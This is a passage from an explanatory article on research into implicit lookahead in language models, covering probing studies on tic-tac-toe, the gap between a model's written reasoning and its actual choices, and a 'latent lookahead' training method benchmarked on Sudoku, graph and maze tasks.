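A third example is more convincing because only one of three legal moves is best. X can win immediately by taking the middle square to complete the centre row. The model took that square, but its explanation was that X could win along a diagonal, which O was already blocking. These are selected examples, and Nagar and Tan don't report how often the model gives a false reason for a correct move.

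Nagar and Tan also trained probes on the model's hidden states. The probes identified the strategic situation, such as a forced win or the need to block, about equally well before and after training (0.69 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers conclude that the model learned to make better use of information already in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, without learning to search. However, the probes read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the probes would therefore miss a search that took place while the model was writing.

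Both studies suggest that written search is an unreliable record of how a model chooses. In four-in-a-row, the models wrote lookahead that had little effect on the move, so counting written plies can overstate how far they look ahead. In tic-tac-toe, a model chose correctly despite a false explanation, so some of the useful computation may not appear in the text. A stronger test would change a specific claim, such as replacing a losing reply with a winning one, and check whether the model's move changes accordingly.

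### Extra steps in the hidden states

Latent lookahead adds computation without generating more words. *Thinking into the Future* illustrates the idea with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could be 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to commit to a number for the first cell before it fills in the later one.

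With latent lookahead, the model does the following before it writes the first cell:

1. It takes its last hidden state and feeds this back in as the next input, in the place where a written token would normally go.
2. It repeats this for a set number of steps, which gives a row of hidden states.
3. It processes the whole row together, so that later states can influence earlier ones.
4. It predicts the next token from the first state in the row.

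During training, the first state in the row learns to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. The model also learns ordinary next-token prediction, and the total loss is the sum of the two losses.

The researchers tested this on two-layer transformers trained from scratch on each task. They compared it with ordinary training and with "pause tokens", which add the same number of positions but don't require the model to predict later tokens.

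| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (finding a connection in a graph) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The improvement on 9×9 Sudoku is large. The maze result is much weaker, since a three-point difference on a test set of 200 mazes means only six more correct answers.

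In latent lookahead, the model refines a single prediction instead of generating and scoring separate solutions, as a tree search would. It learns to do this because its training target is the one correct continuation. The prediction may start as a mixture of several possibilities. A hidden state can give some probability to both 1 and 3, and in the 4×4 puzzles the first state moved towards one answer as the model added steps.

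### What a gain from search reveals

If next-token training already gave a model full lookahead, adding explicit search should help very little. A large gain is therefore evidence that the model's lookahead was incomplete, unless the gain comes from something else, such as extra computation.

A player with exact values gains nothing from deeper search, so the 286 points MAV gained from search must reflect errors in what it computes in a single call. This gain doesn't show that MAV has no implicit lookahead, since search would also improve a model that looks ahead imperfectly.

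The comparison with pause tokens helps rule out a longer input as the main cause of the gain from latent lookahead. More layers didn't explain the gain either, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80.0% of the 4×4 Sudokus, while the two-layer model with latent lookahead solved 93.5%. The researchers also tested the extra steps and the training to predict later tokens separately, and neither worked as well as the two combined. So these networks could learn a useful form of lookahead that ordinary training hadn't given them.

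But these were tiny networks trained on a few thousand puzzles, while large language models learn from a huge variety of text. The researchers also added latent lookahead to two language models already trained in the usual way, with 1 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The gains were small and inconsistent. On school maths problems, the larger model's score rose from 38.0% to 39.0% with four latent steps, but was 37.9% with six.

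*Thinking into the Future* suggests that these models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly, which would leave less for the new method to add. That would explain the small gains, but they could also have other causes. The maths problems may not require much lookahead, or the further training may have been too short to teach the new skill. The Sudoku results are especially hard to explain by existing lookahead. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solved few puzzles before the method was added, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it solved no more afterwards.
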